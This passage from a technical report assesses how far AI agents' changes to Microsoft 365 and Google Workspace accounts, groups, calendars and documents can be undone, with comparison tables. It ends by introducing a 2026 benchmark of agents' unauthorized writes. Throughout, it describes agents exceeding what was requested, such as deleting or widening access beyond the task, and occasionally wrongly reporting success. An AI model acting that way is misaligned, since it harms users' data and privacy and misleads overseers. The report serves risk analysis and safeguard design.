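A restored account may differ slightly from the original. According to Microsoft, the administrator sets a new password and must pass it on to the user. If someone else has taken the username, one of the two people needs a different one. Microsoft also removes any of the user's additional addresses that someone else has taken. On one page, Microsoft describes licences as returning even when none are free, but on another it tells administrators to make sure enough are available and to add one afterwards, so an administrator should check the licence after any restoration.

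OneDrive files have a separate retention period from the user's account. Microsoft keeps a deleted user's files for 30 days by default, though an organisation can change this, and then holds them in a recycle bin for another 93 days. The files can therefore outlast the account by about three months. But Microsoft gives the deleted user's manager access to the files by default, so if an agent deletes the wrong account, the manager may read the user's private drafts before anyone restores it.

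Some organisations keep their main directory on their own servers and copy its accounts to Entra. If an agent deletes only the copy in Entra, the next synchronisation may bring it back. Administrators should delete and restore these accounts in the main directory, which an agent with access only to Microsoft 365 cannot reach.

### Granting an administrator role

An agent acting for a super administrator can make someone else a super administrator with one call. Another call can withdraw the role, but it does not undo what the person did while they held it. They might have reset a colleague's password, exported mail or authorised a service account to act as any user in the tenant. That service account would keep its access after the person lost the role.

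Revoking an administrator role does not reverse what the user did while holding it. If an agent gives the role to the wrong person at 9:00 and an administrator revokes it at noon, the list of administrators is correct again, but someone still has to go through the log for those three hours and reverse each unwanted change separately. If the user read a salary file in that time, that cannot be undone. Google's *Prebuilt administrator roles* mentions a delay of up to 24 hours after a super administrator role is assigned, but the delay may be shorter, so an organisation cannot rely on having a full day to catch an error.

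Preventing the grant is therefore much better than withdrawing it. Google's User Management Admin role suits an agent that only looks after ordinary accounts, because its holders cannot assign administrator rights or reset an administrator's password. Google also offers two-person approval ("multi-party approval"). Where this applies, a role assignment waits until a super administrator approves it, according to Google's *Assign specific admin roles*.

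A restored Entra account regains any administrator roles it held before deletion, according to Practical 365's *Updating the User Principal Name When Restoring a Deleted User Account*. If an agent restores a former administrator's account to retrieve a few files, it also restores that person's administrator rights, and a rule that covers only role assignments can miss this. The organisation should check which roles a deleted account held before anyone restores it.

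### Account operations compared

Nearly all these operations change access, credentials or availability, so Waghmare and Sufi's scheme would put them in R3 or R4 and require approval. Since that does not help an organisation decide which operations deserve the most attention, the table classifies each one by how well an administrator with sufficient rights could recover from it.

| Operation | Class by recovery alone | Means of restoration | Window | What is lost |
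|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create an account | Compensable | Delete the account | No limit | Charges; secrecy of anything the new user read |
| Rename | Compensable | Change the name back | No limit | Google: data in an old ChromeOS profile. Microsoft: working links to shared files |
| Reset a password | Hard to recover | Give the user a new password | No limit | The old password; access until the user gets the new one |
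| End sessions | Compensable | The user signs in again | No limit | Possibly unsaved work |
| Wipe a device | Irreversible | None | None | Data held only on the device |
| Suspend or block | Compensable | Reactivate the account | No limit | Working time; at Google, also mail and invitations sent meanwhile |
| Remove a Microsoft 365 licence | Restorable, then irreversible | Assign a licence again | 30 days | Mail, contacts and calendar after the window |
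| Transfer data | Compensable | Transfer the data back | While the new owner still has it | Possibly the folder arrangement |
| Delete a Google account | Hard to recover, then irreversible | A super administrator restores it | 20 days, with a free licence and the domain still attached | Possibly Vault data at once; everything not transferred after the window |
| Delete an Entra account | Compensable, then irreversible | A User Administrator restores it | 30 days; OneDrive files last longer | The old password and any reassigned addresses; the account after the window |
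| Restore a deleted account | Compensable | Delete or suspend it again | No limit | Secrecy of anything the person read with the restored access |
| Purge an Entra account | Irreversible | None; create a new account | None | The object ID, group memberships, roles and application access |
| Grant an administrator role | Hard to recover; irreversible once the holder discloses data | Withdraw the role and reverse each change made under it | No limit on withdrawal | Secrecy of anything the holder read; any change that nobody can reverse |

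## Groups and access settings

A group can serve as both a mailing list and an access list for files and applications, so an agent that changes it for one purpose can affect the other. If a manager asks an agent to stop sending Dana the finance team's newsletter and the agent removes her from the finance group, she also loses access to the team's files.

### How one change spreads

Groups can contain other groups. If a group called "All sales" includes a smaller group for sales contractors, an agent that adds someone to the contractors' group also gives that person access to whatever colleagues share with All sales, even though the larger group doesn't appear in the agent's call. If someone adds a group to a Google Chat space, Google also applies every later change in the group's membership to the space.

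Google limits this spread for people outside the organisation. If All sales is an internal group and one contractor works for another company, Google filters the contractor out, so they don't get the group's mail or Drive files. But Calendar invitations to All sales still reach the contractor.

A dynamic group includes everyone who matches a rule, such as having Finance as their department. An agent that corrects the department in an employee's profile can therefore add them to or remove them from several groups without editing the groups themselves. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) warns that AI agents can become members this way too. Some agents have their own Entra user accounts, with ordinary fields such as department, so a broad rule written for staff can match them without the group's owner noticing.

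Some Entra rules use the memberOf operator to build one group from the members of another. Microsoft set 3 November 2026 as the deadline for replacing these rules. After the operator is retired, the affected groups keep the members Entra last calculated, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Drops the memberOf Rule Operator for Dynamic Groups* (2026). Microsoft warns that removed members may keep their access. If an agent then removes Dana from the finance group, she may still have access through a second group that used to copy its members.

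### Adding and removing members

An administrator can reverse a removal by adding the person again, but the new membership may differ from the old one. When someone leaves a Google group, Google logs the person and the group, but not whether the person was an ordinary member, a manager or an owner. An earlier log entry may show the role, but Google keeps Groups log events for six months, according to its *Data retention and lag times*.

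The removal entry also omits the expiry date of a temporary membership. If an agent removes a contractor whose membership expires on 31 December and then adds them back without a date, the contractor's access becomes permanent. An agent should save a member's role, expiry date and email preferences before removing them.

In June, Google (2026) announced that when an administrator uses the API to add an outside member to an internal group, the group's settings automatically change to let administrators add external members. Google does not mention any automatic change back when the outsider leaves, so an agent that removes the outsider should also check that setting.

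### Changing who may join, post or read

According to Google's *Admin Audit Activity Events*, the Admin log records both the old and new values when someone makes an ordinary change to a group setting, so an administrator can restore the old value without having saved it. When someone edits a group's description, the log records that the edit happened but not the old or new text.

Restoring a permission to its logged value may not fully undo a change. Some older Google groups have exclusions, which deny a permission to one set of people. Google warns that changing the permission permanently removes any exclusion from the previous version of Groups.

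Closing a group to outsiders can also lose information. If an administrator switches a Google group from external to internal, Google permanently removes the outsiders who belong to it directly. Switching back restores access for outsiders who belonged through a child group, but someone has to add each removed member again by hand. An agent that closes a group of 40 suppliers as a precaution therefore needs to save a list of them first.

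In Entra, a new setting overwrites the old one, and there is no recycle bin for settings. Tenants with a P1 or P2 licence can recover some old settings through Entra Backup and Recovery, which backs up the directory once a day and keeps up to five days of history. An administrator can restore a group's name, description or visibility from a backup, but not its owners or dynamic rules. If an agent overwrites a value within hours of someone setting it, that value may never be backed up.

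Microsoft gives two different figures for the recovery window. Its documentation describes a preview with five days of history, while a September roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) describes a seven-day service that is already generally available, with a 30-day version planned for December. It is safer to plan for five days until the 30-day version arrives. Microsoft's list of recoverable group properties omits membership, so an administrator should test whether a backup restores members before relying on it.

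### Changing an automatic rule

Google logs the old and new text of a dynamic group's rule, so an administrator can copy the earlier rule back. The resulting membership changes are harder to trace because the log names "Google System" as the actor, according to Google's *Groups Enterprise log events*. If an agent's edit to a rule removes 80 people, the log shows one edit under the agent's authority and 80 removals by Google System. A search for only the agent's actions would miss the removals.

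In Entra, the administrator should save a copy of a group's membership rule before it is edited, because the backup service cannot restore the earlier version. Microsoft recalculates membership in the background after an edit, so an agent that checks the group immediately may see the old members and report that nothing went wrong.

Turning a hand-picked Entra group into a dynamic one is also risky, because Microsoft keeps only the members who match the new rule. If an agent converts a project group of 25 engineers and a lawyer using the rule "department is Engineering", the lawyer loses access and every other engineer in the company gains it. To undo this, an administrator needs the original list of 26 names.

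### Deleting and restoring a Microsoft group

Administrators could not recover any deleted group in Microsoft's directory until March 2017, when Microsoft made Microsoft 365 groups recoverable, according to *A Brief History of Soft-Deleted Entra ID Groups* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025). These groups connect a team's shared site, plans and other resources. Security groups, which mainly control access, remained unrecoverable for years. *Keeping track of object deletions in Microsoft Entra ID* (AlexanderZ, 2024) still described them as excluded from soft deletion.

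Until early this year, administrators had to rebuild a deleted cloud security group from scratch. An organisation manages these groups in Entra itself, not on its own servers. Microsoft (2025) scheduled soft deletion of cloud security groups for general release between late February and early March 2026. Administrators can now restore a deleted group within 30 days, with its settings, owners and members, including members selected by a rule.

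Deleting a group immediately removes the access people had through it, even when the deletion is soft. If the group has a SharePoint site or documents, full restoration can take up to 24 hours, according to Microsoft. A group's owner can restore it without an administrator, so an agent acting for the owner has the authority to undo its own mistaken deletion. Microsoft does not offer soft deletion for security groups in some education tenants, or where an organisation uses these groups to target content in older SharePoint components.

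Restoring a deleted group also restores its members' access. If an administrator restores a group 25 days after it was deleted, a member who changed departments in between gets the old access back. The administrator should check the membership list before restoring the group.

Deleting a distribution group (only a mailing list) or a mail-enabled security group (a mailing list that also carries access rights) is still immediate and permanent. Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, manages both types, and Office 365 IT Pros found no sign in November 2025 that it would add soft deletion. An administrator who rebuilds such a group has to reconnect it to everything that referred to the old one.

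Microsoft's audit log uses the same entry, "Delete group", for a security group, which can be restored for 30 days, and a distribution group, which can't be restored. An agent should therefore check the group's type before deleting it. An administrator can also permanently delete a restorable group before the 30 days are up, so, as with deleted accounts, it is safer not to give an agent the purge tool.

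### Deleting a Google group

Google's *Delete a group from your organization* states that a deleted group can't be restored, that its members lose access to anything shared with it, and that mail to its address is not delivered. A Groups administrator can delete any group in the organisation, or several at once.

The deletion log entry includes the group's name but not its members. An administrator with a saved member list could create a new group and add everyone again, but this would not bring back the old conversations. It is unclear whether Drive would treat the new group as the old one, so someone would have to check the shared files.

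An agent can usually achieve the purpose of deleting a group by restricting access to it instead. Google's *Delete a group or stop members from posting* suggests changing who can post and who can view conversations. This is much like suspending an account, because the group and its members remain in place.

On some editions, an administrator can label a group as "locked", which prevents its owners and managers from deleting it or changing its members. The lock does not cover access settings, such as who can post. It also does not restrict Groups administrators, so an agent needs a narrower role that excludes locked groups.

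### Closing access and opening it

If an agent wrongly closes a 300-member group for two hours, the members lose at most 600 hours of access in total, and most will probably not notice. The loss stops growing once an administrator reverses the change. If the agent wrongly opens the group to outsiders, reversing the change stops new readers but does not remove copies that earlier readers made. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same point about cancelled tool calls, and argues that descriptions of an undo should cover its consequences as well as the command. When a request is ambiguous, the narrower setting is usually safer.

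If a group that delivers alerts to hospital engineers stops working for two hours, the outage can cause serious harm. Removing someone from a group also sometimes gives them more access. Organisations apply sign-in rules to groups in Entra, such as requiring a second proof of identity. If a rule applies only to the finance group, an agent that removes an employee from that group also exempts them from the rule. Whether a change increases or reduces access depends on what the organisation uses the group for.

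### A group open to outsiders for two hours

Suppose a company has a 300-member Google group for building notices. A manager asks an agent to let suppliers read them, and at 10:00 the agent changes "Who can view conversations" from members to anyone on the internet. At noon, an administrator restores the old value. To learn whether an outsider read anything, the administrator can make these checks:

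1. **Find out whether outsiders could get in.** According to Google's *Set organization-wide policies for using groups*, the default organisation-wide setting is "private", which disables the public option for individual groups. If it was private all morning, outsiders could not have read the group on the web. If it was public, they could have found the group in a directory and read its whole stored history, not just that morning's messages. (An organisation can require two-person approval for changes to its sharing settings.)
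2. **List everything else the agent changed.** The agent used the API, so the administrator should search the Groups Enterprise log, because the ordinary Groups log covers only Google's web interface. The agent may also have opened the member list, which would expose up to 300 names.
3. **Look for new members.** Someone who joined at 10:30 remains a member after the administrator closes the group to the public, and may keep receiving its mail. The logs record people who join, but Google's *Groups log events* gives a usual delay of up to half an hour, so a search at 12:05 may miss some.
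4. **Look for indirect signs of reading.** Google's *Groups Audit Activity Events* lists no event for viewing a conversation, and neither does the Enterprise list. An unfamiliar sender's reply to a notice would suggest that someone had read it, as would an anonymous download of a public file linked only from the group. The administrator can search email delivery records for 30 days and Drive's log for six months.

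If outsiders had access, these checks can confirm that someone read the messages but cannot prove that no one did. The administrator then has to review the stored messages and work out the consequences of their disclosure. A notice about lift repairs needs no action, but if a message contains a door code, the company should change the code.

### Group operations compared

As with user accounts, the classes below describe recovery alone.

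| Operation | Class | Means of restoration | Window | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a colleague | Compensable | Remove them | No limit | Secrecy of anything they read |
| Add an outsider | Irreversible once they receive or read anything confidential | Remove them and check the external-member setting | No limit on removal | Secrecy of that material |
| Remove a member | Restorable with a saved role, expiry date and preferences | Add them again | While the saved record exists | Mail and access in the meantime |
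| Restrict who may join, post or read | Usually restorable | Put the old value back | Google: while the log or a saved copy exists. Entra: up to five days for supported settings, longer with a saved copy | Access in the meantime; at Google, any old exclusions |
| Close a Google group to outsiders | Compensable with a saved member list | Reopen it and add direct outside members again | While the list exists | Mail and access in the meantime |
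| Open a group to outside readers | Irreversible once someone reads confidential material | Put the old value back to stop further reading | None for what they read | Secrecy of the stored messages |
| Change a dynamic rule | Compensable | Put the old rule back and wait for recalculation | Google: while the log or a saved copy exists. Entra: while a saved copy exists | Access for people removed; secrecy of anything new members read |
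| Make a hand-picked Entra group dynamic | Compensable with a saved member list | Change it back and correct the members | While the list exists | Access for people removed; secrecy of anything new members read |
| Delete a Microsoft 365 or cloud security group | Restorable, then irreversible | An administrator or the owner restores it | 30 days, with some exceptions for security groups | Access in the meantime; the group after the window |
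| Delete a distribution or mail-enabled security group | Hard to recover | Rebuild it from saved records | None | The original group and its connections |
| Delete a Google group | Irreversible | None; a new group replaces only part of it | None | Stored conversations, settings, members and shared access |
| Restore a Microsoft group | Compensable | Delete it again or correct its members | No limit | Secrecy of anything people read with the restored access |
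| Purge a deleted Microsoft group | Irreversible | None; build a new group | None | The original group, its contents and its connections |

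## Calendars and documents

A change to a calendar event with guests can reach people outside the organisation within seconds. The organiser's calendar holds the main record, each guest's calendar shows a copy, and every invitation, update or cancellation is a separate email. The organiser can often restore the record but cannot recall the emails. Document changes can also be only partly reversible, because the old versions the provider keeps contain the text but omit other details, such as who could read it.

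### The event and its messages

If an agent deletes a meeting that its user organised in Google Calendar, the meeting disappears from the calendars of everyone invited. According to Google's *Delete an event*, it stays in the trash of the user's calendar for 30 days, where anyone who can edit that calendar can restore it or delete it forever. After it is restored, guests have to reply to the invitation again, and Calendar crosses out the room on the event if it is no longer free. This hardly matters for a chat between three colleagues, but for a training day with 40 places, the original replies may have been the only record of who was coming, so an agent should save them before it deletes the event.

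Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server* lists nine tools, including one that deletes events but none that restores them, so a person has to restore a deleted event from the trash in a browser. An agent using only this server can create a replacement meeting, but it won't include guests' replies to the original. The agent might also copy the old video link into the new meeting, although Google warns that reusing a Meet code across events can expose meeting details to the wrong people.

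If an agent clears Dana's Friday by removing meetings that other people organised, those meetings go ahead without her, and Calendar notifies each organiser that she has declined.

In Microsoft 365, deleting a meeting from the organiser's calendar sends a cancellation to the attendees, according to Microsoft's *Delete event*. Microsoft Graph also has a "cancel" command, which only the organiser can use. According to Microsoft, this command moves the event to the Deleted Items folder and lets the organiser add a message. It is the better choice for an agent because the organiser knows where to find the event and the message can tell attendees why it was cancelled.

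A cancellation can also leave traces that the organiser cannot remove. When a Google user cancels a meeting with an Outlook user, Outlook keeps the entry and adds "Canceled event:" to its title, according to a support engineer in *Unable to delete Microsoft Outlook Events*, a thread on the forum of the calendar-software company Nylas. If the Google user then restores the meeting, the Outlook user may see both the cancelled and the restored entries.

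### The notification setting

The Google Calendar API's "sendUpdates" setting controls these emails. Google's *Events* lists three values: "all" notifies every guest, "externalOnly" notifies only guests who do not use Google Calendar, and "none" notifies nobody. A supplier outside the organisation therefore gets no email under "externalOnly" if the supplier's company uses Google Calendar. According to Google's *Create events*, a new event appears on the calendars of all guests who use Google, whether or not they get an email.

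Choosing "None" keeps an agent from sending an email someone might regret, but Google warns in *Enum EventsResource.InsertRequest.SendUpdatesEnum*, a reference page for programmers, that with this value events may fail to reach external calendars and some users may lose them altogether. A guest at another company could then turn up at the old time. "None" suits an event without guests, but a meeting with outsiders needs one of the other two values.

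Whether guests are notified by default depends on how the agent reaches the calendar. The ordinary API sends no notifications for a new event by default, although Google adds that some emails might still go out. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the update tool on Google's MCP server notifies everyone by default. A developer who moves an agent from the API to the server without choosing a notification setting may therefore start emailing every guest about every correction. Both routes will stay in use, because Google exempts an organisation's internal agents from the February 2027 rule. Two agents in the same company could therefore carry out the same request, with only one of them notifying the guests.

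The server also gives each tool hints about its risk, which the agent's software can use to decide when to ask for confirmation. Google marks the update tool as non-destructive, which it defines as only able to add things, but the tool can also replace a meeting's description and remove its guests. Software that relied on the hint would allow these changes without confirmation. As a second safeguard, Google lists changes to shared events among the actions that need a user's approval. An agent that runs unattended can take only actions that don't need this approval.

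Microsoft seems to have no equivalent of "none". Qodex's *Delete an Event*, which documents a service that connects to both suites, says that notifications cannot be turned off for Microsoft accounts. Organisations using Microsoft 365 should therefore treat any change to a meeting with guests as an outgoing message.

An agent can also drop guests by accident. When a program changes part of an event through Google's ordinary API, any list it sends replaces the old list. If a meeting has 12 guests and the agent tries to add Dana by sending a guest list that contains only her, she becomes the only guest. Google recommends reading the event first and sending back the complete record. The MCP server's tool avoids the problem by taking added and removed guests separately.

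### One occurrence or the whole series

Google Calendar stores a weekly meeting as a single record with a rule, such as "every Tuesday until 30 June", and works out the individual meetings from the rule. Each meeting has its own identifier, as Google's *Recurring events* explains. If an agent is asked to move one meeting but uses the series identifier, it moves every meeting in the series.

Changing every meeting in a recurring series from a certain date onward takes two requests. The first ends the original series before that date, and the second creates a new series with the change. If the second request fails, the calendar loses the later meetings. To reverse a completed split, the agent has to delete the new series and extend the old one, but the extension may not work the first time. In *Google Calendar API sometimes silently fails to update recurrence rules*, a developer reports that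 Google sometimes accepts a new rule without applying it. Removing the old rule before adding the new one solved this, but it also erased every one-off change to individual meetings. This is one developer's experience, but an agent can check for the failure by reading the series again after each change.

If someone deletes a whole series of meetings, Google puts it in the trash as one item and can restore all of it. If they choose "This and following events", the deleted meetings skip the trash and Google cannot restore them. Outlook users end a series early by bringing forward its end date and sending an update, according to Microsoft's *Cancel all future meetings in a series*. The organiser can later change the end date back, but this requires another update.

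Since July, making a single occurrence of a recurring event more private can make the entire series more private, according to Google. Google ignores attempts to make a single occurrence less private, so an agent has to change the series itself to undo its edit.

### Moving a weekly meeting and moving it back

Suppose a company meets 12 guests from its suppliers every Tuesday. On Monday at 9:00, the organiser asks an agent to move this week's meeting to Thursday. The agent passes the series' identifier to Google's update tool and leaves the notification setting at its default. The organiser approves the change after a quick look at the new time, and 12 emails announce that the meeting is now on Thursdays. At 9:40 the organiser notices the mistake and moves the series back, which sends 12 more emails.

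The series now has its old time again, but some effects of the 40 minutes remain:

- The guests have 24 emails between them, and anyone who reads only the first will come on the wrong day.
- A guest who can never manage Thursdays may have declined the series or sent a colleague's name instead.
- Another guest may have moved a different appointment or changed a train ticket.
- If the room booking moved with the meeting, another team may have taken the room on Tuesdays.
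- Any single meeting that the organiser had earlier shifted, say to avoid a public holiday, may have lost its special time.

When the organiser moves the series back, it is better to notify everyone and add a sentence of explanation. Turning notifications off would spare the guests a second email, but some outside calendars could go on showing Thursday. The organiser also still has to move this week's meeting, which sends another 12 emails. Those would have gone out even if the agent had made no mistake, so counting messages is a poor way to detect this kind of error.

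The mistake is compensable, since it causes some confusion and perhaps the expense of a train fare. It would be irreversible if the agent had also pasted an internal note into the meeting's description, for instance that the company plans to drop one of the 12 suppliers. Waghmare and Sufi's exception for automatic notifications would not cover this case, because the agent wrote the text that the update delivered.

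### Clearing a calendar and deleting a calendar

Nobody can delete a Google user's primary (main) calendar, but its owner can delete every event on it with the API's "clear" command. A secondary calendar's owner can delete the whole calendar with the "delete" command.

Deleting a secondary calendar is permanent and removes it for everyone it is shared with, according to Google's *Delete or unsubscribe from a calendar*. UNC Charlotte's *How do I delete a secondary calendar (a "My calendar")?* gives the same warning. It is less clear whether events cleared from a primary calendar go to the trash, so an organisation should treat clearing as permanent unless a test on a spare account shows that they can be recovered. None of the nine tools on Google's server clears or deletes a calendar, but an agent that uses the ordinary API or another company's connector may be able to do both.

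A request such as "get rid of the holiday calendar" can mean several things. Hiding the calendar is nearly always enough. It removes the calendar from one person's view, and they can bring it back at any time. Unsubscribing also affects only that person, but to get the calendar back they need someone to share it with them again. The owner cannot unsubscribe, so an agent looking for a way to remove the calendar for the owner will find the option to delete it.

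Since November 2025, each secondary calendar in Google Calendar has had a single "data owner", and only that owner can delete it. An agent acting for an ordinary member therefore can't delete a team calendar. The data owner is the account that made the request to create the calendar, so a calendar that an agent creates under a service account may belong to that account. Google recommends creating calendars under a person's sign-in. In July it added an access level that lets an account edit a calendar but shows private events only as busy time, which would suit many scheduling agents.

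### The calendars of people who leave

Since 5 October 2026, deleting a Google account has also deleted the secondary calendars it owns. Google had planned the change for April but postponed it after customers asked for better tools, according to Google's *An update on secondary calendar lifecycle changes and a new API* (2026). Before the change, Google assigned an ownerless calendar to someone who already had the right to manage it. Google describes the deletion as permanent, so restoring the account probably does not bring back a team's holiday calendar. Since June, administrators have been able to transfer individual calendars through the API without the new owner's confirmation. An agent that handles departing employees should check that the transfer worked before it deletes the account.

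Google's *Cancel or transfer events or secondary calendars before deleting a user* sets out different rules for events on the primary calendar. A transfer covers only future events that have at least one guest or room and are not private. Google cancels the private ones and leaves past events behind. The new owner receives the transferred events in a new secondary calendar. An agent told to "move Dana's calendar to Sam" would therefore lose part of it even if every step succeeded, and transferring the events back would not restore the private appointments.

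An administrator can also cancel all of a person's future events. The process starts about ten minutes after the request, and Google sends no notifications, to avoid sending guests too many emails. That is reasonable for someone who has left, but if the agent picks the wrong person, the guests get no warning and the organiser may not find out until nobody comes to a meeting. An optional setting cancels every deleted user's events after 21 days, also without notifications, one day after the last chance to restore the account.

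### Old versions of a document

Text edits are among the easiest of an agent's changes to undo. Google Docs and Microsoft's online Word save work continuously and keep a version history, which lists earlier versions with the time and the editor's name. Anyone who can edit the document can restore an earlier version. The restored text becomes the newest version, so anyone who restores the wrong one can try again.

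Files uploaded to Drive, such as PDFs and spreadsheets from other programs, have less protection. Google may delete their old versions after 30 days or once a file has 100 of them, unless someone marks a version to keep. An agent that uploads a new copy of a budget every 15 minutes would reach 100 versions in 25 hours. If its first upload contained a mistake, the last good version could be gone about a day later. Marking the current version to keep before the agent starts prevents this.

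Where the agent writes also affects who can read a document and who controls its version history. Glama's *Hardened Google Workspace MCP*, the security notes for a connector with extra protections, describes two cases. In the first, a new document takes on the permissions of its folder, so if the folder is shared with an outside party, that party can open the document immediately. The connector cannot tell which folders are shared this way. In the second, the agent writes confidential information into a document that belongs to an outsider. The outsider also controls the version history, which still contains the information after someone removes it from the text.

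### From the trash to permanent deletion

A file in Drive's trash stays there for 30 days unless someone empties the trash sooner, and its owner can restore it during that time. Google then deletes it from the user's Drive, but an administrator has another 25 days to recover it before Google purges it, according to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*. If an agent puts a file in the trash on 1 March and nobody touches it, the administrator can recover it until around 25 April. If the agent also empties the trash on 1 March, that deadline moves up to around 26 March.

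Some tools delete files without moving them to the trash. The Drive API's "delete" command removes a file permanently, while moving a file to the trash is an update to the file. A connector's "delete file" tool could use either method. An organisation should find out which one before it lets an agent use the tool, because after a permanent deletion only an administrator can restore the file, and only within 25 days.

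When an administrator restores deleted files, they return to their old location but without their sharing settings. Google states that the user must share each restored item again before others can open it. A project plan shared by 60 people would be visible only to its owner. Unless the agent saved the access list, the owner has to reconstruct it from the log or wait for colleagues to report that they have lost access. Taking a file out of the trash within the first 30 days generally avoids this, because a file keeps its access list while in the trash.

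The administrator can only restore everything the user permanently deleted within a chosen range of dates, not a single file. Suppose an agent permanently deletes a contract from Dana's Drive on the day she clears out 300 old files, some containing personal details she was supposed to delete. Recovering the contract also recovers the 300 files, and someone has to delete them again. A restoration can take several days and stops if it reaches a storage limit. Only one can run at a time, and starting a second stops one of the two.

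As with dynamic groups, Drive's log can list "Google System" as the actor for a change that an agent set off. This happens when Drive automatically deletes a file 30 days after the agent put it in the trash. If a user empties the trash sooner, the log lists the user instead.

Vault's retention rules can preserve a file beyond the 25 days. A Vault user can search for a retained file and export a copy, but no one can restore it directly to Drive. The export saves the content, but uploading it creates a new file with a new address, so links to the original stay broken. Placing a hold on a user's files before a large clean-up prevents the purge, but it keeps all of them.

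Files in a shared drive belong to the team, so they survive the deletion of a member's account, according to Google's *Restore a deleted user's Drive files*. An organisation that keeps its internal documentation there does not lose it when someone leaves.

### SharePoint, OneDrive and Notion

SharePoint, which holds teams' shared files in Microsoft 365, normally keeps a deleted file for 93 days, as OneDrive does. If a user empties the recycle bin, the file moves to a second bin that an administrator can open, but the 93 days still run from the original deletion. If the user empties the bin on day 90, the administrator has three days to restore the file. In Drive, the administrator always has 25 days from when the user empties the trash. Microsoft's total is still longer than Google's maximum of 55 days, unless someone with sufficient rights also empties the second bin.

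Microsoft also lets people restore a whole OneDrive or SharePoint library to a point in the previous 30 days. This helps if an agent has damaged hundreds of files, but it undoes everyone's changes since that point, including the good ones.

Many organisations keep internal documentation in a wiki, a set of linked pages that staff edit together, using a service such as Notion. Notion pages can contain other pages, so an agent that deletes a page called "Old onboarding" also deletes every page beneath it, some of which may still be in use. Notion normally keeps deleted pages in its trash for 30 days and can restore them together.

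How long Notion keeps page history depends on the customer's plan. It has offered 7 days on the free plan, 30 on Plus, 90 on Business and no limit on Enterprise. An agent's bad edit may therefore be recoverable at one company but not at another. Since providers change these terms, an organisation should check its plan's current limit before it treats wiki edits as restorable.

### What version history leaves out

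A version history records a document's content, but not its access list, owner or location. Restoring last week's text therefore does not remove a stranger whom the agent added yesterday. If the agent moves a file from the finance folder to a company-wide folder, more people may be able to read it, and restoring an old version does not move it back.

A comment thread may hold the only record of why two departments agreed on a clause. If an agent deletes the thread while tidying the page, restoring the text may not bring back the discussion. An agent that prepares documents for publication should work on a copy, so the original keeps its comments.

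Version history also doesn't cover anything outside the file. Links on other pages lead to a particular file or heading, so they break if an agent replaces a document with a new one or renames its sections. If a colleague downloaded the document, emailed it to a client or pasted a paragraph into a slide while it contained the error, correcting the original doesn't change those copies.

### A plausible wrong edit

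A small, believable error in a page may go unnoticed, whereas a deleted page is usually noticed because somebody looks for it. Suppose a company asks an agent to shorten its expenses guide, and the agent changes the time allowed for submitting a claim from 60 days to 30. The new sentence reads well and the rest of the page is correct. The person who asked for the edit checks only the length and tone, and misses the error.

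Over the next four months, 15 employees find receipts more than 30 days old and decide not to claim them. When someone in finance notices, whether the old text can be recovered depends on where the guide is stored. In Google Docs, it is probably still in the version history. In Notion, it is gone if the plan keeps only 30 or 90 days of history. If the guide was an uploaded PDF, the old version is probably gone too, unless someone marked it to be kept.

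The text is easy to fix because the finance department knows the rule and can retype the number. But if each of the 15 gave up £80, the company owes its staff £1,200 and does not know whom to pay. Other documents may also repeat the 30 days by now, including the slides for new employees. The consequences could have been much worse if the page had described how to shut down a machine or what dose to give a patient, and even an unlimited version history would not have changed them.

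A retention window starts when a document is changed or deleted, but people discover mistakes when they next need it. For example, if staff use a budget template every April and an agent deletes it in May, Drive's 55-day window ends in July, nine months before anyone looks for the file. For documents that people rely on but rarely open, checking edits when they are made helps more than a longer window. The agent can list every number, date and name it changed, and the document's owner can compare them with the original in a minute or two. The agent can also submit its edits as suggestions, so the old text stays in place until the owner accepts them.

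### Calendar and document operations compared

The classes again describe recovery alone. "Restorable" assumes that nobody has acted on the changed content in the meantime.

| Operation | Class | Means of restoration | Window | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a meeting with guests | Compensable; irreversible if the invitation discloses something confidential | Cancel it and explain | No limit | Guests' time; secrecy of the invitation's text |
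| Move one meeting or a whole series | Compensable | Put the old time back and notify guests | No limit with a saved copy | Guests' time, possibly the room and one-off changes |
| Change "this and following" (Google) | Compensable with a saved copy | Delete the new series and extend the old one | While the copy exists | Possibly replies and one-off changes |
| Delete a meeting or a whole series (Google) | Compensable, then irreversible | Restore it from the trash | 30 days | Replies, possibly the room |
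| Delete "this and following" (Google) | Hard to recover | Rebuild the meetings from a saved copy | None | The original meetings and replies |
| Cancel a meeting (Microsoft) | Compensable | Retrieve it from Deleted Items or create it again, then invite guests | Depends on the mailbox's settings | Guests' time, probably replies |
| Clear a primary calendar (Google) | Irreversible unless a test shows otherwise | Rebuild it from a saved copy | None to rely on | All events |
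| Delete a secondary calendar (Google) | Irreversible | None | None | The calendar, for everyone who shared it |
| Transfer a leaver's events (Google) | Hard to recover | Transfer them back; recreate private events | While the new owner still has them | Private events |
| Edit a Google document | Restorable | Version history | Usually no fixed limit | Colleagues' later edits, if someone restores the whole version |
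| Replace an uploaded Drive file | Restorable, then irreversible | Version history | About 30 days or 100 versions, unless someone marks a version to keep | The old content after the window |
| Edit a Notion page | Restorable, then usually irreversible | Page history | 7 days to no limit, depending on the plan | The old content after the window |
| Move a Drive file to the trash | Restorable | The owner takes it out | 30 days | Little, if the owner acts in time |
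| Empty Drive's trash | Hard to recover, then irreversible | An administrator restores everything from a range of dates | 25 days | Sharing; the files after the window |
| Delete a SharePoint or OneDrive file | Restorable, then irreversible | Recycle bin, then an administrator's second bin | 93 days in total | The file after the window |
| Create a file in a folder open to outsiders | Irreversible once an outsider reads confidential material | Move or delete the file to stop further reading | None for what they read | Secrecy of the content |

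## How often agents change the wrong thing

An organisation needs to know how often an agent will make a wrong change, as well as which changes it can undo. Researchers published two measurements of how often this happens in 2026, both from simulated offices. In both, agents that were good at finishing tasks still made changes nobody had asked for.

### Unauthorized writes in 201 office tasks

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), by researchers from Macao Polytechnic University and three medical institutions, introduced SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets (records of problems that staff are working on). Each task starts with a simulated office and a request such as "Move the Apr 22 review to 11am." The researchers listed the changes each request authorizes, and any other change an agent makes counts as an unauthorized write. The one general exception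 is that an agent may mark a message as read when it replies to, files or deletes it.

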